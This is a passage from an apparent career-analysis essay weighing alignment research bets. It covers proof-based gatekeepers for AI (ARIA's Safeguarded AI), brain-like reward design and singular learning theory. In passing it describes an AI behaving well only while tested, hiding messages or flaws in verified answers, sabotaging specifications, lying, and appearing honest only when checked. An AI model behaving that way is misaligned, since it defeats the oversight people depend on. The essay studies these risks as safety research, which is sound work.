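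In *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, Gautheron (2023) compared the work of 2,094 high-energy physicists before and after their field had to reconsider its research priorities. The Large Hadron Collider started up in 2010 but found nothing beyond what existing theory had predicted, while astrophysical experiments raised new questions. The physicists tended to move towards topics where they had less to learn, and many moved into dark matter research. Those whose collaborators had varied expertise changed direction more, and collaborators mattered most for moves between distant topics.

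Gautheron distinguishes "conversion", in which scientists use what they know for a new purpose, from "displacement", in which they largely abandon it. Most advice to take the moonshot in one's own field is advice to convert. Daniel Murfet did this when he took singular learning theory from mathematics to alignment. For an expert in formal methods, moving into neuroscience would be displacement, unless they found a neuroscience problem that needed proofs.

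### How far this evidence applies to alignment

Citations depend partly on things that don't help to align AI. De Rassenfosse and colleagues treat them as a product of both the quality of the work and the standing of its author. Researchers who switch fields lose standing immediately, even if their ideas are as good as before. A researcher or funder who only wants the problem solved can ignore much of that loss, but not all of it, because an unknown researcher will find it harder to get grants or persuade a company to try a method.

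Some of the penalty seems to be a real loss of ability. Hill and colleagues found that patents further from an inventor's earlier work also had less market value. They used another team's estimates of that value, which were based on how the owner's share price moved when each patent was issued. Investors had money at stake and little reason to care about the inventor's standing among academics.

Even experts who choose the alignment bet closest to their own field have to change fields to some extent. Suppose Ada, the formal-methods expert, has spent ten years verifying chip designs. To work on a bet about proving that AI outputs are safe, she has to learn how neural networks behave, what could go wrong with them and what other alignment researchers have tried. She will cite new journals and work with new people. If this puts her in the middle of Hill and colleagues' scale, where the hit rate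 is about 5%, and the neuroscience bet would put her at the far end, where it is 2.2%, her skill ratio is about 2.3 (5 ÷ 2.2) rather than 3.4.

Moving into alignment may be easier than moving into an established science, because newcomers have less existing research to learn. But much of the work in a neuroscience-based alignment bet is neuroscience, a large and mature subject. Ada might be at a small disadvantage on a problem that only alignment researchers have studied, and at a much larger one on a problem that requires her to know how the brain produces motives.

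People who switch to work on alignment may also be unusual. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that scientists tend to avoid large moves even when a new topic has substantial grant money. Someone who moves because they think a problem is urgent may work harder at learning a new field than someone whose old grant ran out, but they may also be overconfident about how quickly they can learn it. An individual can't learn from career data which of these applies to them.

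For a mid-career expert with at least five years left to work, a skill ratio of about 2 seems a reasonable starting point. It should be higher for someone with only two or three years left, and close to 1 for a new PhD student. These are guesses based on careers in other sciences, and an expert would learn more by spending a few months on a real project with people in the other field. They would risk losing those months, but would gain a collaborator in that field if the project went well.

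### What expertise is worth when AI does specialist work

The careers in these studies took place mostly before AI could do much research. Hill and colleagues' data cover papers up to 2020, and Xiang and colleagues' data cover applicants up to 2023. AI has since changed what specialists do, most of all in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists had used this assumption for years to argue that many other problems were hard. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

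The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) overturned two more standard assumptions. One was that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. The paper showed that the exponent is at most 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two human authors simplified and strengthened it. People whose comparative advantage was finding difficult proofs now face strong competition from AI.

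In *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (2026), Helmut Hofer, a mathematician who started collaborating seriously with AI in May 2026, describes how much more there is to come. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts on 6 October. By the next day it had withdrawn three and revised fourteen others, and by 22 October its catalogue listed 719. About 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians still had to check that the formal statements matched the papers' claims, and work out what they could learn from the proofs.

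AI is less consistent at the research that AI companies do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. So an expert's advantage over AI can differ greatly between two parts of the same job.

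#### When proofs become cheap

Making proofs easier to produce makes formal-methods projects more promising, because a project that once needed fifty specialists might now need five. But it can also make each specialist less important. Ada originally estimated that F had a 4% chance of success and that she would contribute 15% of that chance, so her work would add 0.6 percentage points on F, compared with 0.5 on N.

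Suppose AI can now write most of F's proofs. F's chance of success might double to 8%. But if proofs were most of what Ada had to offer, her share of what F still needs might fall from 15% to 5%. Her contribution would then be only 0.4 percentage points, and she should move to N even though F would be more likely to succeed than before.

Specialists could easily miss this, because every new proof by an AI would look like progress for their field, and they might take it as a reason to stay.

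#### When AI makes it easier to switch

Somebody entering a new field can now ask an AI to explain its papers, carry out its standard calculations and search for connections to what they already know. For example, Hofer had helped develop a theory of spaces whose dimension can vary and, while writing the paper, asked a model whether the theory might be useful in AI. The model found a paper Hofer hadn't known about, which already used the theory to build neural networks that can change dimension.

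This is one case, and the connection was already in print. But if AI often helps people find and learn what they need, Ada's share of the work on N would rise. An increase from 5% to 8% would raise her contribution there from 0.5 to 0.8 points. AI would help other people in the same way, so almost everyone's skills would differ less between fields. An expert's choice would then depend more on which bet is most promising and less on what they studied.

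AI may make newcomers more likely to mistake work on an easier problem for progress on the original question. Hofer describes a model that repeatedly replaces a difficult connection with an easier problem nearby. A specialist would probably notice the change, but a newcomer might not. Wentworth complains that alignment researchers make the same kind of substitution on their own, and an AI collaborator could help them do it faster.

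*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers are running up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. An independent researcher retraining in neuroscience will have much less to spend, so these tools may make switching fields easiest for people who already have jobs at AI companies. Funders who want experts to change fields could pay for computing as well as salaries.

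#### When choosing the problem is the hard part

If AI can solve well-defined problems, people who can find the right problems and define them well may become the scarce resource. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But when they had leading AI agents write research papers on open-ended questions, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

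METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train models very effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as writing proofs or programs. Nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice.

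Alignment has many problems of the second kind. A computer can check whether a proof follows from its assumptions, but not yet whether those assumptions leave out the way a superintelligent system would actually cause harm.

These results may not last. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests because they expect newer models to do better. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no single achievement in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, but that future jobs will be radically different. An expert who spends four years retraining therefore has to guess what people will still be needed for when the training ends.

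If AI soon becomes better than people at choosing problems as well as solving them, Ada's choice of field will make little difference after that. She should therefore give more weight to the possibility that human judgement stays valuable for several years. She should also prefer work that produces something useful early, in case human judgement loses its value sooner.

Judgement about problems is partly specific to a field. Hofer had spent several years developing a mathematical direction before AI became useful for working on it, and that experience helped Hofer decide which of the model's suggestions were worth pursuing. Specialists can often recognise a dead end long before they can prove it is one. This skill may become more valuable as AI gets better at following up whatever people suggest.

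Knowing what matters in formal methods doesn't tell an expert what matters in alignment. Irving's proposal to write alignment problems in the language of each discipline requires people who understand both alignment and the discipline. A specialist who knows only their own discipline could formulate an elegant problem that has nothing to do with dangerous AI, and an AI might solve it within a week. For most experts, learning enough about alignment to avoid this is probably more useful than learning another technique in their own field.

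Ada's decision may therefore depend on which part of her expertise F needs. If she is good at writing specifications and noticing what they leave out, she might still supply 15% of what F needs after AI takes over the proofs. With F's chance of success at 8%, her contribution would be 1.2 percentage points, twice what it was before, and she should stay even if AI has made it easier to switch to N. She can test this by giving a current model a small piece of the project, from the first vague question to the finished proof, and seeing where she still has to help.

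## A formal-methods bet: proving that AI outputs are safe

Ada's bet F could be guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for letting AI act only after a computer has checked a proof that the result will be safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users got round its safety measures within a day. Testers can show that a system is unsafe by finding one bad output. If they find none, they may have looked in the wrong places, or the system may have recognised the test and behaved well until it was over.

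The proposals have three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of what could happen when the AI acts
- a safety specification, which states precisely which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI's output meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

### A battery controller

Proponents often suggest this approach for electricity grids. Operators balance supply and demand very cautiously, and Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. An AI controller might do the job more cheaply, but a mistake could black out a city.

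A much smaller case is a town that gets its electricity through a line that can carry 50 megawatts and has a battery that can add up to 15. An AI controller makes money by selling power from the battery when prices are high, but it could sell too much and leave the town short in the evening.

Grid engineers supply the world model. The town never uses more than 60 megawatts, it uses more than 50 for at most two hours each evening, and the line does not fail. The specification is that the town must always have as much power as it needs. So the battery has to provide at most 10 megawatts for two hours, or 20 megawatt-hours. Any plan that leaves at least that much in the battery before the evening peak is safe. If the AI submits a plan that leaves only 12 megawatt-hours, it cannot prove the plan is safe, and the verifier rejects it.

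The engineers' model puts demand at 60 megawatts or less, and the proof covers every possibility up to that limit, so they did not have to predict demand exactly. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that could really happen, along with some things that couldn't. This approach loses income, since on most evenings the battery will hold power that could safely have been sold.

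A real grid has too many parts for anyone to write the proof by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) planned to have AI do much of the work. AI systems would help engineers write the world model and the specification, and people would audit both. Other AI systems would search for the proof. Nobody would have to trust those systems, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, which is much easier than finding one. Real specifications would also involve probabilities. One of Dalrymple's examples requires less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing.

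The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If new car chargers push demand to 66 megawatts, the line and battery together can supply only 65, and the town loses power even though the proof contains no error. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such mistakes. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each time step, a plan with a safety proof covering n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

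(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in a million for each five-minute period. The guarantee then holds with at least 99.97% probability over a day, but only about 90% over a year.

Engineers can reduce this problem by proving safety over short periods and adding a simple backup controller. A monitor compares the real grid with the model and switches to the backup if they diverge. The town's backup might stop selling power and recharge the battery. Before each action, the verifier then needs to check only that the backup could still keep the town supplied afterwards.

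With a superintelligent system, the same parts would form a container that releases only answers with proofs. The AI might still hide a message or a flaw in an answer that met the specification. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple proposes asking only for answers that are provably unique. Someone who wanted a face mask would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design qualified. The AI could then influence the world only by giving that design or refusing.

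### What a formal-methods expert can supply

Ada could design the language for the world model, write the specification in it and build the verifier. She could also make large proofs manageable by splitting a system into parts and proving a property of each. But she does not know whether the town will ever use more than 60 megawatts.

She needs people who understand the system for that. A team funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to model pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. AI may be able to learn some models from data instead. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that do this and measure how far the simplified model departs from the original. Someone still has to judge whether the data covered the conditions that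 matter.

Ada can contribute more to the specification. She might notice that "the town always has enough power" doesn't rule out the battery catching fire. But she has no special authority to decide how much risk of a blackout the town should accept for cheaper electricity. Broader ideas such as harm are much harder to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. A measurable substitute for harm may work well in ordinary cases but fail once a capable AI searches for ways to satisfy it.

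Developers also have to use the gatekeeper, the whole arrangement that stands between the AI and the world. Whether they do depends partly on the safety tax, which is the money, time or performance lost by using a safe method instead of an unsafe one. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this tax to fall as developers reuse models and specifications for each new AI system. In the meantime, a battery owner who used the gatekeeper would earn less than a rival who took more risks.

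### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA has put £59 million into this bet through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed and originally directed. In 2024, Dalrymple set out to disprove three common claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that AI which provably met a specification would be uncompetitive, and that nobody would use it even if it could compete. One part of the programme would build tools for modelling and proof, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced that nine teams would work on applications.

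Dalrymple's largest ambition was for countries to agree to use the most advanced AI only inside proof-based safeguards. They might agree if he could show that such safeguards could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level within 15 years, while delivering more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

In November 2025, with applications about to close, ARIA cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning track. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He expected AI companies to soon produce many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund, so he no longer saw much value in a dedicated team. ARIA moved the £18 million to its tools, and later dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems too.

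Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then took over as director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the new thesis published in May, says the programme changed direction because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove the security of important software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices.

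Neither reason was a failure of the mathematics. Faster AI progress made the proofs easier but left less time to use them. Dalrymple said in 2022 that the agenda would take five to ten years, which many people thought far too optimistic. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the modelling work is on track to produce useful tools by the end of 2027. But he thinks the whole system would need to be ready now to keep the world safe from a dangerous superintelligence.

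The mathematics also has not passed its hardest test, which was to produce an AI controller with proven safety limits that could run a complex system better than controllers without such limits. This was part of the original plan, but ARIA cancelled the funding call before choosing a team.

Secure software is an easier target. Earlier this year, a team at the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports their proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. That specification fits in one sentence, and the proof needs no model of the weather or of human behaviour. Software companies also have their own reasons to want fewer security holes. But success would solve much less of alignment. Secure software makes it harder for a rogue AI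 to break into other computers, but it doesn't make the AI do what people intend.

### Why Dalrymple changed his approach

Dalrymple is now the programme's technical adviser. In the interview he says that engineers could still build the container, and that the problem is getting everyone with enough computing power to use it. He thinks China's leaders won't agree to slow down because they have enough reason to expect that their attempt to make their own advanced chip-making machines will succeed, even if it ultimately fails. He also thinks companies and governments would accept strict limits only if they all believed the risk was very high, and they don't all believe that.

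He has also become more optimistic about ordinary AI models. Before he turned to containment, he studied moral philosophy at Oxford but could not work out how to train a machine to be wise. For years he questioned new language models to see whether they were getting wiser. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were the first to convince him that language models were.

He now works on what he sometimes calls alignment with awakening. He believes that some moral claims are truer than others and that wisdom is the ability to recognise the truer ones. He thinks wisdom traditions have made progress on this over thousands of years, and that AI can learn from them.

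Part of Dalrymple's evidence comes from experiments in which a model trained on insecure code started praising Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training them in one virtue tends to improve the others. Training them only to pass tests can do the opposite, and he thinks this is why OpenAI's o3 lied so much.

The experiments suggest that very different kinds of bad behaviour are linked in current models, but they do not show that the link will hold in systems much more capable than people, or that there are moral truths for those systems to discover. Dalrymple himself describes the empirical evidence as "not as significant as my non empirical vibes." Others have no good way to check his impressions, so his change of mind is weak evidence for the new approach.

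This case is more useful as an example of an expert applying the break-even rule. Dalrymple had an unusually large advantage in formal methods, but he came to think the world was less likely to adopt containment, and less likely to need it if models were turning out well. He still sees a use for proofs. He expects some AI systems to go rogue, and hopes the well-behaved ones will cooperate against them by proving to each other that their work is reliable.

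### Objections to verification as a route to AI safety

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people can prove things about systems of symbols but not about the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this did not prove that the rover would land. By one estimate, about four fifths of the risk that a Mars mission fails comes from things other than software.

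Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact, and that monitors and backups can catch some of its mistakes. Martinez Suñe, who now works at ARIA, adds that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Ammann also points out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down. That is an advantage for a power grid, where an engineer can read the 60-megawatt limit and object if it is wrong.

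Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, does not think formal verification is enough. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the approach moves the problem into the world model without solving it. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

The two sides disagree most about biology. Some proponents want DNA synthesis machines to come with proofs that they cannot produce anything dangerous. Dickson says that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple one. Ammann suggests checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect people.

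This calculation is much smaller and shows why a model need not include everything. It would also block some useful gene therapies and miss dangers that do not involve infecting people, such as a crop disease. Scientists would still have to predict reliably how each viral protein interacts with proteins on human cells. Hatfield-Dodds thinks biology is far from ready for proofs about what is safe for humans.

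Hatfield-Dodds also says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. Guaranteed safe AI can avoid this problem by checking what the model produces, such as a program, an engineering design or a small, single-purpose neural network. This works for software and batteries, but not for chatbots. Ammann agrees that the approach is a poor fit for them, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what safe conversation is.

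This limited scope is probably the most serious objection to treating the approach as a solution to alignment. Dalrymple estimates that only 5–12% of GDP comes from tasks where people could specify a unique correct answer, and companies will want to use AI for the rest as well. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a trivial loop of code can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that carries them out. A gatekeeper could therefore work perfectly wherever people used it and still not cover the most dangerous systems. Ammann's best reply is that many narrow uses could add up, especially if they protect power, water and computer networks from rogue AI. That would make a takeover harder, but other people would still have to align the AI.

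Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would help much with models and specifications until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. As AI takes over more of the proofs, the remaining mistakes will increasingly be in the specifications and assumptions. AI can help people write those too, but a misaligned system could slip in an error that nobody notices. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. This matters because the bet is meant to help if mainstream alignment methods fail, but it may need those methods to work for a few more years.

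A correct proof is no use if the company runs a different system from the one it verified, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether this is the case. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware could help, but Ammann's thesis says that adapting them will take further work.

### The conditions for success

Ada gave F a 4% chance of success. She can check that figure by listing the conditions that must hold for F to succeed and estimating how likely each one is if the earlier ones hold. The percentages here are invented.

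| Condition | Chance | Ada's control |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI can produce proofs for realistic systems | 80% | Inside |
| The system that runs is the one in the proof | 90% | Partly inside |
| The world model allows for what really happens | 70% | Outside |
| The specification rules out the harms that matter | 70% | Mostly outside |
| AI assistants do not sabotage the model or specification | 80% | Outside |
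| Developers of dangerous AI use the gatekeeper in time | 15% | Outside |

Multiplied together, these give about 4%. If formal-methods experts made the first condition certain, F's chance would rise only to about 5%. If worse prospects for international agreement halved the last figure, F's chance would fall to about 2%, and Ada's 15% share would be worth 0.3 percentage points. She should then move to N, where she would add 0.5 points, even though nothing had gone wrong in formal methods.

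## Bets from neuroscience and from mathematics

Ada's alternative, bet N, could be research on brain-like AI, AI that learns and plans much as a human brain does. Steven Byrnes, who has written about the subject since 2019, thinks today's large language models will keep improving for a while and then level off. He expects somebody to eventually work out the brain's learning algorithm or reinvent something similar, and he wants researchers to know how to align the resulting AI before that happens.

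### Where a brain-like AI would get its motives

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts life with almost no useful knowledge, like a neural network before training. It gradually builds a model of the world and uses that model to plan. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution fixed most of its workings in advance. It produces innate reactions such as crying and sends the reward signals that train the learning part. Humans and squirrels have similar learning parts, but people learn to deceive each other and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering parts reward different things.

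The steering part has to respond to things it has no concept of. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. The shame comes largely from the steering part, but evolution could not have built in the idea of a scientist. Byrnes suggests that the brain solves this with circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning part and learns to predict one innate reaction, keeping the connections that improve its predictions and gradually losing the rest.

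For example, babies laugh when they sense a little danger but are otherwise safe, as when someone tickles them. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this laughter will pick up on whatever patterns in the learning part come before it. As the child learns about confusion and social awkwardness, these can trigger laughter too, even though the steering part represents neither.

The brain's reward function is the rule that turns events and thoughts into rewards. Byrnes thinks that all human desires ultimately come from it, including compassion and a sense of justice. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026), he supports this with the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games by trial and error. If MuZero's reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start pursuing a good cause.

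Byrnes treats the design of the reward function as the alignment problem, because whoever builds a brain-like AI will have to write one. The obvious choices are dangerous. An AI rewarded for making money, for example, will look for ways to do so, including ones its programmers would have ruled out if they had thought of them. Like MIRI, Byrnes expects that trial and error will no longer fix such problems once the system is more capable than its programmers.

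Byrnes has two rough plans for doing better, and he thinks both have severe problems. One is to teach the AI concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from labelled examples, then make it find them rewarding. But it can be unclear how these concepts apply in unfamiliar cases. Byrnes asks, for example, whether it is helpful to talk a religious fundamentalist out of believing in a false god. An AI that keeps learning will meet many cases like this, and nobody knows how to make it settle them in ways people would endorse.

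The other plan is to find out which innate signals make people care about each other and give the AI something similar. At least a few people turn out wise and kind, so the plan can work in principle. Byrnes's biggest worry about it is that human social instincts might produce good behaviour only when people live among others who think at the same speed and have comparable power, and that developers may be unable to reproduce those conditions for a superintelligence.

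### A physicist who learned neuroscience

Byrnes trained as a physicist and has no PhD in neuroscience. He began blogging about AI safety while working full-time and raising two young children, and learned neuroscience because he thought the problem required it. The Astera Institute, a nonprofit, has supported his research since August 2022.

His career counts against the simple rule that researchers should stay in their own field. The break-even rule implies that physicists who see no promising alignment bet in physics should leave the field, however good they are at it.

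Byrnes also picked a question that few specialists were asking. His impression is that neuroscientists have published thousands of papers on how brains learn from rewards, and almost none on what makes something rewarding. A newcomer to the second question therefore has less to catch up on. Still, Byrnes's career is only one example, and people know about it because they found his work useful.

Byrnes later gave up part of the advantage he had built. In 2024 he wrote a sketch of how the brain might produce compassion and the urge to follow social norms, which he considered huge progress. He judged that further neuroscience would yield less, so he spent 2025 trying to apply what he knew to alignment. This went much more slowly, because neuroscientists can check their ideas against decades of experiments, but nobody has a brain-like AI to experiment on. Byrnes left work he found easier for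 work he thought mattered more, which is the reverse of the drift Wentworth complains about.

By the end of 2025 he had a more detailed account of social rewards but still could not say what would happen if an AI had them. In January 2026 he made reward function design a priority in his list of open problems. His later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* still describes the choice of code as unsolved.

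Byrnes cautions experts who hope to do alignment work on ordinary science grants. He looked for projects that would satisfy a conventional funder and also help with AI safety, and found the compromise much worse than he had expected. He thinks his few spare hours of blogging were far more useful than full-time work on the best such project he could find would have been. His warning matters less for neuroscientists whose experiments already bear on alignment.

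### What career neuroscientists can bring

Byrnes mostly theorises from other people's experiments. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he says his hypotheses need much more data, especially from connectomics, the mapping of connections between individual neurons. Career neuroscientists could supply this data with their existing tools.

The essayist in Asterisk proposed in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specialised training signals, and now wants large brain-mapping projects to look for them. One suggestion is to compare the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. A neuroscientist who did this would be using existing skills for a new purpose.

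Some laboratories have already found relevant circuits. Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help produce something like loneliness and that drive isolated mice to seek company. David Anderson's group at Caltech found other hypothalamic neurons that control mating. Young songbirds have dopamine neurons that respond to how closely each note matches the song the bird is copying, but these signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which connect to separate compartments of a learning centre.

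These findings fit the idea that brains contain many innate training signals, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of Byrnes's theory. None of them shows that Thought Assessors exist, and a circuit for loneliness in mice is far from explaining human compassion. The essayist expects proper tests to require very large mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

Neuroscientists and psychologists also disagree about Byrnes's starting point, which is that the cortex learns from scratch. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has endorsed this view. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. If they are right, some human motives may depend on structures that a reward function alone would not reproduce.

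Ada may have more to offer N than she thought. When she estimated that she would supply 5% of what N needs, she assumed she would work mainly as a neuroscientist. But one of Byrnes's top-priority open problems calls for her kind of training. The problem is to prove anything at all about what the contents of a learned world model mean. Without that, nobody can prove much about the goals of an AI that defines its goals in terms of that model. Byrnes concedes that the problem may be intractable.

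She would also have few colleagues. Byrnes estimates that technical alignment research unrelated to language models gets well under 1% of the roughly $150 million a year in AI safety funding, so a new person on N is unlikely to duplicate much of others' work.

### Whether advanced AI will resemble the brain

The essayist accepts that if large language models are enough for advanced AI, we can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's account of the brain. Byrnes doubts that they are enough. In January 2026 he pointed out that no language model could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He also argued that these models get most of their abilities by imitating people, which limits how far they can go beyond what people already know.

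AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October counts against his argument about imitation. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can run a company, which is a much more open-ended task.

Advanced AI could also resemble the brain in only some ways. Byrnes thinks reward functions matter for any AI that learns mainly by trial and error, whether or not the rest of it resembles a brain. Companies already train language models partly by trial and error, so better reward functions could help even if nobody ever builds an artificial cortex. Findings about the hypothalamus would carry over less easily to language models because, unlike a baby, a language model starts by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

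When pressed, Byrnes says he expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it might come sooner or later. If a different kind of superintelligence arrives first, his work may never be used.

Ada gave N a 10% chance of success. The table lists the conditions this version of N needs. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that the first dangerous AI will be sufficiently brain-like, the other five conditions would each need a chance of about 83% to reach 10% overall. That seems very optimistic for a problem with no known solution. At 60% each, N's chance of success would be about 2%, and her 5% share would add only 0.1 percentage points, less than the 0.3 points she would add to F even if the prospects for adopting the gatekeeper had halved.

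| Condition | Neuroscientist's control |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the innate signals behind human social motives | Inside |
| The cortex learns largely from scratch | Outside, though experiments can test it |
| Someone turns the findings into a reward function and a way of training with it | Partly inside |
| The resulting motives stay good in an AI far more powerful than people | Outside |
| Dangerous AI learns from rewards in a sufficiently brain-like way | Outside |
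| Developers use the work in time | Mostly outside |

### Singular learning theory

Mathematicians can find alignment problems much closer to their training. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) sorts open problems by branch of mathematics, so logicians, probabilists and geometers can each start with what they know. One question for geometers is which solution a neural network will learn when many would fit its training data. Daniel Murfet works on this using singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed.

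The question matters because two models with the same training scores might have learned different things, one to be honest and the other to appear honest whenever people can check.

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, which measures its errors. Singular learning theory looks at how much room there is around a solution. It considers all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the best, and measures the volume they occupy. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

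volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many parameter settings give almost the same result. Such a solution counts as simple in this theory.

Suppose a network has one parameter, w, whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², it stays below ε when w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). This range is 2ε^(1/2) wide, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With ε at 0.0001, the range is 0.02 wide for w² and 0.2 wide for w⁴. Making ε 10,000 times smaller narrows the w² range by a factor of 100 and the w⁴ range by a factor of 10.

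With more parameters, λ can also fall because parameters compensate for each other. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a loss equal to (u + v)². Lowering v cancels the effect of raising u by the same amount, so λ is 1/2, whereas it would be 1 if each parameter mattered separately. Classical statistics often assumes that every parameter matters separately, which makes λ half the number of parameters. Neural networks break that assumption, and their λ can be much lower.

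#### Why learning would favour a small λ

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which gives every parameter setting a probability according to how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. A region with more good settings gets more probability in total. Suppose solution A has loss L_A and coefficient λ_A, and B has L_B and λ_B. After n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of A is roughly

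n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

If A and B fit the data equally well, the odds of A over B are about n^(λ_B − λ_A). After 10,000 examples, the odds would favour a solution like w⁴ over one like w² by about 10 to 1, since 10,000^(1/4) = 10.

If A and B don't fit equally well, which one the formula favours depends on the amount of data. Suppose A's λ is lower by 10 but its loss is higher by 0.001. The formula favours A up to about 117,000 examples, and the more accurate B after that. A network that followed the theory might therefore learn a simple approximation first and replace it later. Researchers have used λ to identify such stages of learning in small language models.

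If λ helps determine what a network learns, developers could choose training data that make the solution they want simpler than the alternatives. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, turned this into a method. They estimate how much each property they care about would change if a given training example had more weight. They call these numbers susceptibilities and collect them in a matrix, χ. For a small change dh in the weights, the properties change by

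dμ = χ dh

Patterning runs this calculation backwards. Researchers choose the change they want, dμ, and compute

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. This gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect.

### Tests on trained models

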